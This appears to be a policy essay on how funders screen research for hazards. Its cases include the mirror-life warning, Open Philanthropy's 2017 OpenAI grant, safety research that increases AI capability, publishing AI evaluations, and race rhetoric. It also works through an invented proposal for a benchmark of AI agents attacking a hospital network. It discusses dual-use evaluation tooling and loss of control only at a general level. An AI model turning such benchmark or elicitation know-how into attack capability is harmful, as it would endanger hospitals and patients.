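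In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the synthetic biologist John Glass told Ornes (2026) in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. They hoped for new drugs that would not provoke an immune reaction and clues to the origin of life. The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union supported related work.

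The properties that make mirror molecules attractive as drugs might also make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a bacterium whose molecules were all reversed. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it either. If a hardy strain escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

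Scientists had already published the basic warning. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* which said that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and a 2010 *WIRED* article that made a similar point. Hardly anyone followed up on the warning. According to Ornes, chemists did not know how far synthetic biologists had got, synthetic biologists did not know what chemists were building, and the 2019 meeting included no immunologist. Evidently, a warning can be published in a leading journal and still not reach the people who decide what to fund for 27 years.

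Open Philanthropy did look into it. Accounts differ on who had the idea, though they could both be true. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Kevin Esvelt, the critic of DEEP VZN, took his concerns to the funder. Ornes writes that someone on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team had suggested the subject, and that in 2019 the organisation began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research, including on mirror life.

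In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, who had voted against publishing one of the bird flu papers. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none could. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the American grant in 2019. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, the UN, the British and Singaporean governments, and American and Brazilian science funders.

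### The decision to publish

The warning, by 38 researchers, appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. The researchers judged that the capability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. That gave funders time to act while nobody had much to lose by stopping. JCVI, the institute where Glass works, said in its release that the researchers wanted further scrutiny of their findings and a wider discussion.

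Mirror life also differs from the weapon design in the numerical example because the people most likely to create it were well-meaning scientists, who could not avoid the danger unless warned. They worked in several countries and disciplines, so private letters would have missed many of them. Esvelt opposed publishing a list of dangerous viruses but helped publicise this danger. These positions are consistent if the list would have helped people make an existing threat, while the warning would mainly discourage people from creating a new one.

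The researchers recommended against permitting research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, even those with engineered safety features, and said funders should "make clear that they will not support such work" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Their recommendations allowed research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue, but some summaries blurred the distinction. AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, reported a call to halt "mirror life research", which a chemist making mirror proteins might easily think included their own work.

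### Which funders have declined

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said that it will not support efforts to create mirror organisms, according to Glass in an article summarised by Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. Renaissance Philanthropy followed on 18 November 2025 with a statement, *Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms*. Ireland reports that several American funders have either refused to fund such work or told their synthetic biology grantees to avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse.

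In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* found that no major international funder outside government had a specific policy on mirror biology. Its list of funders to watch included Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

Refusing was easy for the funders that did so. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, so these funders probably turned down no applicants. Sloan had also helped pay for the scientists' discussions, so it was hardly a sceptic won over by the evidence. The public funders that supported the work in 2019 have more influence, and Ireland writes that researchers have scaled back or abandoned those projects. That probably matters more than the statements.

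Still, unlike a private refusal, a public one lets other funders know that a proposal rejected elsewhere may be coming to them, which helps against the unilateralist's curse. It also saves young scientists from spending years preparing for a project that nobody will fund.

### Objections, and the dispute over ribosomes

Some scientists think the danger is too remote to justify much restriction. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he considers a broad moratorium on early research premature. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas put them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. These are weak arguments against refusing to fund the organism itself, since a refusal gives up almost nothing if nobody can make one, but they are better arguments against restricting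 the chemistry that leads there.

Other critics question the biology, pointing out that certain sugars called glycans already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, says that British government advisers were uncertain about the danger, because reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody has tested a complete mirror bacterium, and the researchers who issued the warning do not want anyone to make one.

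Scientists can test parts of the hypothesis without going that far. A computer simulation by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggested that few existing antibiotics would work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who co-wrote it, told Ireland that the next question is whether immune systems would fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The centre has listed experiments, with grants to support them, that would not bring anyone closer to making one. Funding these experiments is an unusually good use of money because the results would be valuable whichever side they favoured.

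Researchers disagree most about mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs more cheaply than chemists can today. Adamala would stop at mirror ribosomes because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome is still a long way from a mirror organism. Fady could accept mirror ribosomes outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living organism or a synthetic cell.

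A funder could write Fady's condition into a grant, but it would bind only that grantee. Once the team published its method, any other laboratory could take the next step. In Lewis and colleagues' terms, the ribosome may be the hardest missing piece of the puzzle. A funder that has ruled out mirror organisms should therefore be reluctant to fund a mirror ribosome, at least until the immune experiments produce results. It could support cheaper chemical ways of making the same drugs.

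### Developments through 2026

By early 2026 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board noted that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. KZ24.news reports that RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

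Binding rules have been slower to arrive. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* still called for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The American policy of July 2026 covers any microorganism, so its ban on dangerous research would probably apply to a project to build a mirror bacterium. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that American government documents on high-risk research mention mirror organisms, but does not explain what they require.

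### What the RAND factors would have advised

RAND released its toolkit ten months after the warning, so the scientists could not have used it. Nobody could have turned the information into a weapon with "little or no modification", so on a strict reading it was arguably not an information hazard of concern, and the scientists would not have needed the toolkit. But Atanda and colleagues name mirror life among the subjects the toolkit should cover, and a careful reviewer would have gone through its factors anyway.

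| Factor | Mirror life in December 2024 | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| **How new the information was** | The basic danger had been in print since 1992, but the detailed case was new | Towards publishing the warning, with more care over the details |
| **Who could misuse it** | Nobody yet, and for at least a decade only a large and expert programme | Towards publishing |
| **How bad the harm could be** | Possibly worse than any known pandemic | Towards caution |
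| **Whether anyone could contain it** | Probably not, once it had spread in the environment | Towards caution |
| **Whether publication would help prevent it** | Yes, because funders and scientists could stop working towards it | Towards publishing |
| **Other benefits** | Outside experts could look for errors | Towards publishing |

A reviewer would probably have given the lowest score for likelihood and the highest for impact. The grid puts some such cases in the intermediate group, where the advice is to publish without the hazardous details. Atanda and colleagues also tell reviewers to rely on their own judgement in this corner of the grid.

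The hardest judgement was probably how much to publish about feasibility. The technical report assesses how somebody might make mirror bacteria as well as what they might do, and a reader who wanted to build one would start with that part. Funders need some of the same information, because a programme officer who has never heard of a mirror ribosome cannot tell which chemistry grants lead towards an organism. The scientists could have named the critical components in public and given the fuller analysis only to funders and governments. But publishing most of the evidence was probably right, because sceptical chemists, whose behaviour most needed to change, would otherwise have had to take the central claim on trust.

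The publicity may still do harm. Esvelt believes that someone could turn mirror bacteria into a weapon, and any government or terrorist group can now learn from the coverage that prominent scientists consider them exceptionally dangerous. A state has little reason to want a weapon that would also destroy its own crops and people, and a group that did want one could not make it today. If mirror chemistry becomes much cheaper, such a group will be able to do more with the warning, and funders will have less control over who does the work.

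## Grants for AI research, from OpenAI in 2017 to today's funds

Funders could easily refuse to support work on mirror organisms because nobody was close to making one. AI funders have had a harder choice, since well-financed organisations were already trying to build the systems that worried funders. A funder could give these organisations nothing and have little say in what they did, or fund one of them in the hope of influencing it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy chose to fund OpenAI, a nonprofit founded in 2015 that later released ChatGPT.

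### What the funder expected from OpenAI

*OpenAI general support* (2017) reports that OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal and recommended $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member.

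The funder expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It wanted to work closely with an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

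The grant page mentions misuse and unintended consequences as general risks of AI, but Open Philanthropy's most specific worry there is about openness. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the danger, but that keeping some breakthroughs secure might instead prove important. This is a concern about information hazards, although the page doesn't use the term. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and the funder no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

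The main text of Open Philanthropy's page on its 2017 grant to OpenAI does not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI development or intensify competition. This is a serious omission, because Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly for advancing the state of the art, which made it worth influencing but also risky to support. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so Open Philanthropy may have had reservations that it kept private.

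The advice Open Philanthropy received was not fully independent either. Its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates relied largely on its technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and says it also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, but it does not report what they thought. Readers would have learned more from a short account of the strongest objection, and who made it, than from the disclosures.

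### The dispute over whether it sped up AI

Critics of the grant argue that the $30 million let OpenAI run more experiments or avoid worse terms from other backers. They say this sped up OpenAI's progress, made its rivals hurry to keep up, and left everyone less time to make AI safe. Karnofsky has agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He and the critics disagree about whether the grant sped up progress.

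Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, reviewed messages from the time and spoke to Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. Its other early backers might also have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%", which seems right, since it had already existed for more than a year. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, according to its page *Dustin Moskovitz*, so he is not a neutral judge.

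The table compares his two possibilities with the one his critics have in mind. The effects are inferences, since nobody has measured them.

| If Open Philanthropy had refused | Likely effect on the pace of AI | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Other early backers gave more** | Almost none | The board would have lacked one advocate for caution |
| **OpenAI turned to investors sooner** | Possibly faster, because investors want products | Commercial pressure would have started earlier |
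| **OpenAI spent less for several years** | Probably slower, unless rivals hired its researchers | More time to prepare, but no seat on the board |

Old messages cannot show which of these would have happened. Even OpenAI could not have known in 2017 what its backers would offer if one of them withdrew, or which experiments would succeed. The benefits are just as hard to establish. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky was "holding space" for safety concerns and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that account does not identify a decision that Karnofsky changed. If he did change one, confidentiality may prevent anyone from saying so.

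In February 2019, during the grant, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of caution, but no public evidence connects the delay to Karnofsky.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made a different criticism, which does not depend on the money. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, which was approval as a safety venture. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His account of OpenAI's motives is speculative, because large early backers of an organisation often get a board seat without any hidden bargain. But he identified a real risk that a careful funder's support can persuade researchers and donors that an organisation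 is safe to join or fund, which could speed up its work even if the money would have come from elsewhere.

Competition grew after the grant. By 2021 some OpenAI researchers, alarmed at how fast the company was moving, had left to found Anthropic, now a rival, with Amodei as its chief executive. This shows how little a funder can predict about the effects of backing a group of ambitious people, though it doesn't show that the grant caused the rivalry.

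Open Philanthropy could have paid only for the safety research that OpenAI first asked about, but that would not necessarily have been safer. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019) warns the funder's staff about well-financed applicants who propose an appealing project they would carry out anyway, because the grant then pays for something else. If OpenAI already intended to do the safety research, a restricted grant would have freed money for building more capable models. A restriction works only if the applicant would otherwise have done less of the work the grant pays for.

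On balance, the board seat was a defensible bet on influence, given how important OpenAI became. It is harder to defend the funder's failure to discuss acceleration in public. The funder planned to review in depth, after three years, whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing risk. If that review took place, publishing it would help other funders more than another argument about what might have happened.

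### When safety research makes AI more capable

A funder can avoid paying AI developers and still speed up their work, because safety research sometimes produces methods that make AI more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano and other safety researchers developed it partly to help AI systems follow human wishes. It then helped turn language models, which had mostly continued the text they were given, into assistants such as ChatGPT that millions of people wanted to use.

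Opinions differ on how to judge reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It made models better behaved, and developers under commercial pressure would probably have found something similar anyway. But it also brought in customers and investment, which paid for more powerful models. A funder in 2017 would have needed unusual foresight to predict that commercial effect.

Current work has the same ambiguity. To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators have to get the best performance from it, and their methods can also help anyone who wants a more capable model. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a 2025 call for proposals from Coefficient Giving, cites one study in which extra training improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points. Coefficient Giving asks for more research on which improvements raise performance most for the effort. A regulator needs that information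 to know how dangerous a model could become after release, but an AI company could use it to decide where to invest.

An invented example shows how a funder could weigh the two effects. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and each additional year of preparation would lower that risk by one percentage point. A new safety technique lowers the risk by 0.2 points but also makes powerful AI arrive sooner. If it arrives one month sooner, the lost preparation time adds about 0.08 points, and the technique is worth funding. If it arrives three months sooner, the lost time adds 0.25 points, and the technique does more harm than good. The two effects balance at 2.4 months.

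Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but the example suggests asking how soon developers would discover the technique without the grant, and whether they would use it mainly to make models safer or to sell them. Research that helps people detect deception in a model will usually do well on these questions, while a general method for making models reason better will do badly, even if its inventor calls it safety research.

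A funder can also reduce the problem through the research it asks for. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research does not require applicants who design more transparent models to make them competitive with mainstream ones, so researchers can give up performance for the sake of understanding. Open Philanthropy also seeks better ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which would make it less capable in the areas where people worry about misuse.

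### Publishing evaluations

Evaluations create an information hazard when they show people how to misuse a system or give them tools to do so. Much of the thinking on this goes back to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The paper followed the dispute over GPT-2, when critics of OpenAI's delayed release borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University had built and released their own version to show that holding back the original was futile. Another team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could learn to detect such text.

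Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a company can fix it within weeks and send everyone the correction. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can correct. Tools for detecting fakes are of limited help because an attacker can use the detector to discard the fakes it catches. When Grover's developers filtered the articles Grover generated in this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

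Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Who those people are depends on what a researcher releases. A scientific idea mostly helps experts, computer code helps people with less skill, and a finished model helps those who could not afford to train one. A funder can therefore ask a grantee to publish the idea and withhold the code, or the reverse, depending on which group it thinks is most likely to cause harm.

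Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A large funder can apply the answer more widely than a single scientist can, because it can put the same publication rule in dozens of grants.

Open Philanthropy helped fund the researchers, who concluded only tentatively that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress. They also set aside dangers such as military instability, so a funder that uses their questions will need other questions to deal with a security dilemma.

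By 2025 Coefficient Giving was looking for practical answers to the publication problem. In its evaluations call, it offered money for guidance on disclosing results responsibly, handling dangerous test questions and "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". The last is a risk because developers like to improve their scores. A company can use a public test of hacking ability to measure how dangerous its model is, but the company, or anyone else, can also use the test to train a model that is better at hacking.

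### Talk of a race

AI grants can contribute to a security dilemma through what grantees say as well as what they build. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to distinguish the effects of a real AI race from the effects of describing AI development as a race. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Officials who believe a rival is racing will spend more and restrict less, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

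Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. That year, OpenAI's leader, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats this account from the *New Yorker* and reports that one official concluded he was making a sales pitch. Open Philanthropy's grant page does not mention the possibility that a grantee might make such an argument.

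Open Philanthropy also made policy grants to RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Transformer names both among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on competition with China. Former CSET staff helped develop the October 2022 rules that restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now renamed, is its main funder, so Transformer had no obvious motive to exaggerate the connection.

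These grants may have reduced one danger while increasing another. Defenders of the chip rules can argue that a country with a secure lead has less reason to rush and more time to work on safety. But Paxton argued that China may see its exclusion from a powerful technology as a threat.

Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric has exaggerated China's AI ambitions. Transformer reported in 2026 that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power for a single project. However, several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring it, and a government could keep a more ambitious programme secret.

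Evidence that such talk changes Chinese behaviour is weaker. An American researcher who attended a 2025 conference in Shanghai recalls a Chinese participant complaining that the new American AI plan's opening declaration of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. A June 2026 essay collection from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge similarly warns that the idea of a race can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

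In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against a race to superintelligence from two assumptions often used to justify one: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, a state that is about to lose the race has strong reasons to start a war first. They also argue that a race would make developers more likely to lose control of what they build. The argument is aimed at people who accept the two assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, can reject both the argument and the race.

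Slowing down might also carry risks. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the race or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the greater danger. If uncertainty about a rival's progress tempts governments to attack, a longer wait could give them more opportunities. The collection also suggests an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. In Jervis's terms, this would make offence easier to distinguish from defence, which is hard with AI because the same model can serve a hospital or an army.

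A funder can screen a policy grant without settling these disputes. It can ask whether the grantee's case for action depends on the claim that a rival is about to win. If not, the grantee can leave the claim out. If so, the funder should check the evidence for the claim as carefully as it checks the budget.

### What Coefficient Giving asks applicants

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its recent calls help show how far these ideas have reached application forms. The clearest question about harm is in its AI governance call, which closed in January 2026. Under "Project risks", Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* includes the question of whether the applicant has "identified significant potential failure modes and downside risks". Coefficient Giving doesn't expect applicants to prove that a project is free of risk or list everything that could go wrong, but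 to focus on the risks that matter and show that they can decide how to respond.

This question is sensible for a broad programme, but it doesn't mention information hazards or security dilemmas. A thoughtful applicant might still raise them, saying that a report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, or that a study of Chinese capabilities could alarm officials on both sides. Another applicant could mention only an ordinary project risk, such as delay. The funder also considers the question mainly at the second stage, after assessing a short expression of interest for strategy, track record and judgement.

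Some rules in the same call affect the unilateralist's curse. With the applicant's permission, Coefficient Giving can share a proposal with more than 20 other philanthropists. This lets funders compare their views, although they may simply defer to Coefficient Giving, and it spreads any hazardous details more widely. Coefficient Giving usually leaves projects costing less than $200,000 a year to other funders, but it welcomes those that others have rejected. Most of these rejections will have been for ordinary reasons. Coefficient Giving could easily ask applicants who refused and why, which would catch the occasional project that another funder thought dangerous.

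The application instructions in the 2025 call for technical safety research, which had a budget of about $40 million, contain no question about information hazards or about making AI more capable. Applicants begin with a 300-word description. The call has separate criteria for each of its 21 research areas. Choosing those areas is a kind of screen, since it steers money towards work the funder thinks is mainly protective, but two teams can study the same subject with very different side effects.

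The evaluations call is the most puzzling, because the funder understood the hazards well enough to offer money for solving them. A new test had to measure a capability relevant to a global catastrophe, concern AI agents (systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision), reflect real performance, be very difficult and follow good scientific practice. None of these requirements deals with misuse of the test. The funder says applicants should keep some questions private, but its stated reason is to stop models from learning the answers in training, which would spoil the results. Keeping questions private also happens to make misuse a little harder.

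Coefficient Giving's staff may well ask more when successful applicants discuss their plans with a grant investigator. Levine's list of internal questions gives some idea of what reviewers considered in 2019. It includes "How could this grant end up having no impact?" Levine also suggests imagining what a smart, sceptical friend would say, and encourages staff to ask other likely funders for their opinion, which helps guard against the unilateralist's curse. An obvious addition is to ask how the grant could do harm, since critics of the OpenAI grant think it had a large impact in the wrong direction.

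### An invented benchmark proposal

Suppose a university team asks a foundation for $1.5 million to test whether AI agents could attack a hospital's computer network. The team plans to build a simulated hospital, compare the agents with professionals and beginners, and write software that gets the best performance from each model. It would then publish everything, including a table ranking American and Chinese models.

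The proposal fits the criteria in Coefficient Giving's evaluations call, and its benefits are plausible. Coefficient Giving paid for some tests under an earlier call that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes have already used to examine new models before release. Independent tests are valuable because AI companies have an incentive to play down the dangers of their own products. The foundation decides to support the project, but not the publication plan.

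| Part of the project | What could go wrong | Funding decision | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The simulated hospital and its tests** | Attackers could practise on it, and developers could train models to pass | Fund, using only weaknesses that manufacturers have already fixed | A general description and a few easy examples |
| **Software that improves the agents' performance** | It would be a ready-made tool for attackers, and might help make agents more capable in general | Fund, because weaker software would understate the danger | Nothing beyond its existence; share it with vetted evaluators |
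| **Comparison with beginners and professionals** | Detailed records could teach beginners what to do | Fund | Overall results |
| **The ranking by country** | It invites companies to compete at hacking and governments to see a race | Refuse | Whether each model needs stronger safeguards |

Working through Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, the team can see why it can't rely on the usual habits of computer security. Manufacturers may have fixed every weakness in the tests, but hospitals keep equipment for years and are often slow to install fixes. Publishing the full set would help attackers before it helped the slowest hospitals. The software deserves even more care, because it would be most useful to people who know enough to run it but not enough to write it.

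Reporting which models need stronger safeguards also shows attackers which ones to try. If a company controls access to its model, the team can warn the company privately and publish after it has had time to respond. If anyone can download the model, the company cannot take it back, so the team may do better to publish one result for a group of models without naming the worst.

The foundation should consult a hospital security specialist about the tests and a government evaluator about who may see the software. AI companies can check the results for mistakes, but they should not decide what the team publishes. Someone who knows Chinese AI policy should read the announcement. At least one adviser should have no financial tie to the foundation. If the team had proposed to test biological design instead, the foundation would also need a biosecurity expert, because NTI has not published its framework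 for such work.

The team fairly objects that other scientists cannot check a test they cannot see, so the foundation pays a second university to inspect the tests and repeat some of the measurements under the same restrictions. The team also loses the public ranking, which would have brought it the most attention. Some applicants would withdraw and take the proposal to a funder that asked fewer questions, so the foundation should tell the other likely funders which part it refused.

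## Which items the screens share, and how well they could work

A foundation writing its own screen could start from six existing texts, which range from one question on British application forms to the 26 questions in the RAND toolkit by Atanda and colleagues. The table compares them on ten items. "Present" means the text covers the item directly, and "partial" means it covers only some of the item or offers it as an option.

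The last column uses the selection criteria in Ruhl's published summary for Founders Pledge, not his checklist. A dash there means only that the item doesn't appear in those criteria.

| Item | NTI's 2026 guidance | NTI's Compact | Atanda and colleagues' toolkit | American policy of July 2026 | British funders' question | Ruhl's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous outputs** | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
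| **Misuse of results** | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Present |
| **Safer alternatives** | Present | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| **Benefit** | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| **The grantee's competence and safeguards** | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | – |
| **Publication plan** | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Absent | – |
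| **Duty to report surprises** | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | – |
| **Consultation with other funders** | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | – |
| **The funder's own publicity** | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | – |
| **Rivals' perceptions** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

The Compact is marked "partial" on some items because its signatories promise to review proposals, but what the review should cover appears only in a list of examples. The list is ambitious in places, with NTI suggesting on-site inspections, audits of laboratory procedures and review by "qualified personnel". Since these are only examples, a signatory could do a great deal or very little, depending on how willing it is.

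The American policy counts an information hazard only if the research could also lead to one of seven listed outcomes. It gets partial credit for consultation because a single panel advises every federal agency and would probably recognise a proposal that another agency had already refused. The British funders ask only about misuse, but in their 2015 statement they also expect researchers to report changes to an experiment.

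All six texts cover hazardous outputs and the misuse of results in some way. Five also cover benefits. The exception is the British funders' text, presumably because they leave benefits to ordinary peer review. Only the NTI guidance tells funders to ask directly about safer alternatives, which deserve more attention because asking about them can turn a refusal into a better grant. RAND may have left this question out because its toolkit is for research that mostly produces reports, where the usual remedy is to cut something from the text.

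Most of the texts neglect the funder's own conduct and how outsiders see the project, understandably, since funders write screens to judge applicants. But a call for proposals can reveal a weakness before anyone has applied, and a funder that never talks to its peers can fall victim to the unilateralist's curse however carefully it questions the applicant. Among the funders discussed so far, Coefficient Giving comes closest to routine consultation, because it shares AI governance proposals with other philanthropists if the applicant agrees.

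Items on security dilemmas are the rarest. Only Ruhl's criteria include one, a preference for projects that outsiders can easily recognise as defensive. Founders Pledge is also unusual in funding talks between rival powers. It lists a $200,000 grant in September 2023 for dialogues between the United States and China on nuclear strategy, so its staff have had reason to think about how one government interprets another. Ruhl's item would be at least as useful in the American policy, since a military agency is more likely to alarm a foreign government than a private donor is.

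### A composite checklist

The checklist below synthesises the six texts and also draws on the disputes over Insect Allies and threat characterisation. No funder is known to use it. The questions come from these sources, but most of the answers are judgements, because few of the texts specify when a funder must refuse. NTI's guidance and the American policy are the main exceptions.

| Question, in order of use | Source | Answer that should stop the grant | Answer that calls for conditions |
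|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Would the call for proposals point readers to a hazard or a weakness?** | Adapted from Atanda and colleagues | Yes, and neither careful wording nor a private approach would prevent it | Yes, but general wording would prevent it |
| **2. Could the work produce something that harms people, animals or crops on a large scale?** | NTI; American policy | Yes, and the law forbids funding it or nobody could contain it | Possibly, or nobody knows: send it to an expert |
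| **3. Could someone misuse the findings, even if nothing dangerous leaves the laboratory?** | British funders; Atanda and colleagues | Yes, many people could, and defenders would have no good response | Yes, but only with details that the team can withhold |
| **4. Would a foreign government have reason to fear the work?** | Ruhl; the Insect Allies dispute | Yes, because it creates a new threat to see whether one is possible | Yes, but a civilian sponsor, a different design or outside visits would help |
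| **5. How much good would it do, and could a safer project do the same?** | NTI | The benefit is too small or remote to justify the risk, or a safer project would provide it | A safer project would provide part of it: fund that first |
| **6. Can this team do the work safely?** | NTI; the Compact | No, and nobody can reduce a critical risk | Not yet, but money, training or another laboratory would help |
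| **7. Has another funder refused it as too dangerous?** | The Compact | Yes, and an independent reviewer agrees with the refusal | Yes, but the team has since removed the problem: write the change into the grant |
| **8. Who decides what the team publishes?** | NTI; Atanda and colleagues | The team refuses any review of hazardous findings | The team accepts review: name the person who decides |
| **9. Will the team stop and tell the funder if it finds something alarming?** | NTI; American policy | No | Yes: make it a term of every grant |

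A programme officer asks question 1 before issuing the call, and again before posting a grant description or press release. Questions 2 to 4 make up the quick screen for every proposal. The quick screen includes question 4 because the officer can usually see who is paying for the work and who will host it, and because a project can alarm a foreign government without involving a dangerous pathogen. Expert reviewers then consider questions 5 to 8 for proposals that raised a concern.

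The question about safer alternatives comes before the one about safeguards because there is little point in perfecting the safety of an unnecessary experiment. If a reviewer later finds that the safeguards are weak, they should reconsider the alternatives, because a safer project that looked slightly worse than the original may now look better.

The checklist would have flagged horsepox and DEEP VZN at question 3 and Insect Allies at question 4. This is weak evidence that it works, since some of the questions came from the disputes over those projects. A fairer test would use proposals that were not used to write the checklist, and would also count how many harmless ones it flagged.

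### False alarms among 1,000 proposals

Very few proposals are likely to be hazardous, so even an accurate screen will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 5 are hazardous. Its quick screen catches 80% of the hazardous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- It flags 4 of the 5 hazardous proposals (5 × 80%).
- It also flags about 50 of the 995 harmless ones (995 × 5%).
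- About 7% of the flagged proposals are hazardous (4 ÷ 54).
- The remaining 946 proposals pass, including 1 hazardous one.

A flag raises the chance that a proposal is hazardous from 0.5% to about 7%. But a funder that refused every flagged proposal would lose about 12 harmless projects for each hazardous one it stopped, so the sensible response to a flag is to examine the proposal more closely.

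Suppose an expert review takes ten hours, catches 90% of the hazardous proposals it receives and wrongly objects to 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewing all 1,000 proposals this way would take 10,000 hours. A ten-minute quick screen of each proposal, followed by expert review of the 54 it flags, would take about 700 hours. The funder then objects to about nine proposals, of which three or four are hazardous, so about 40% of its objections are now right.

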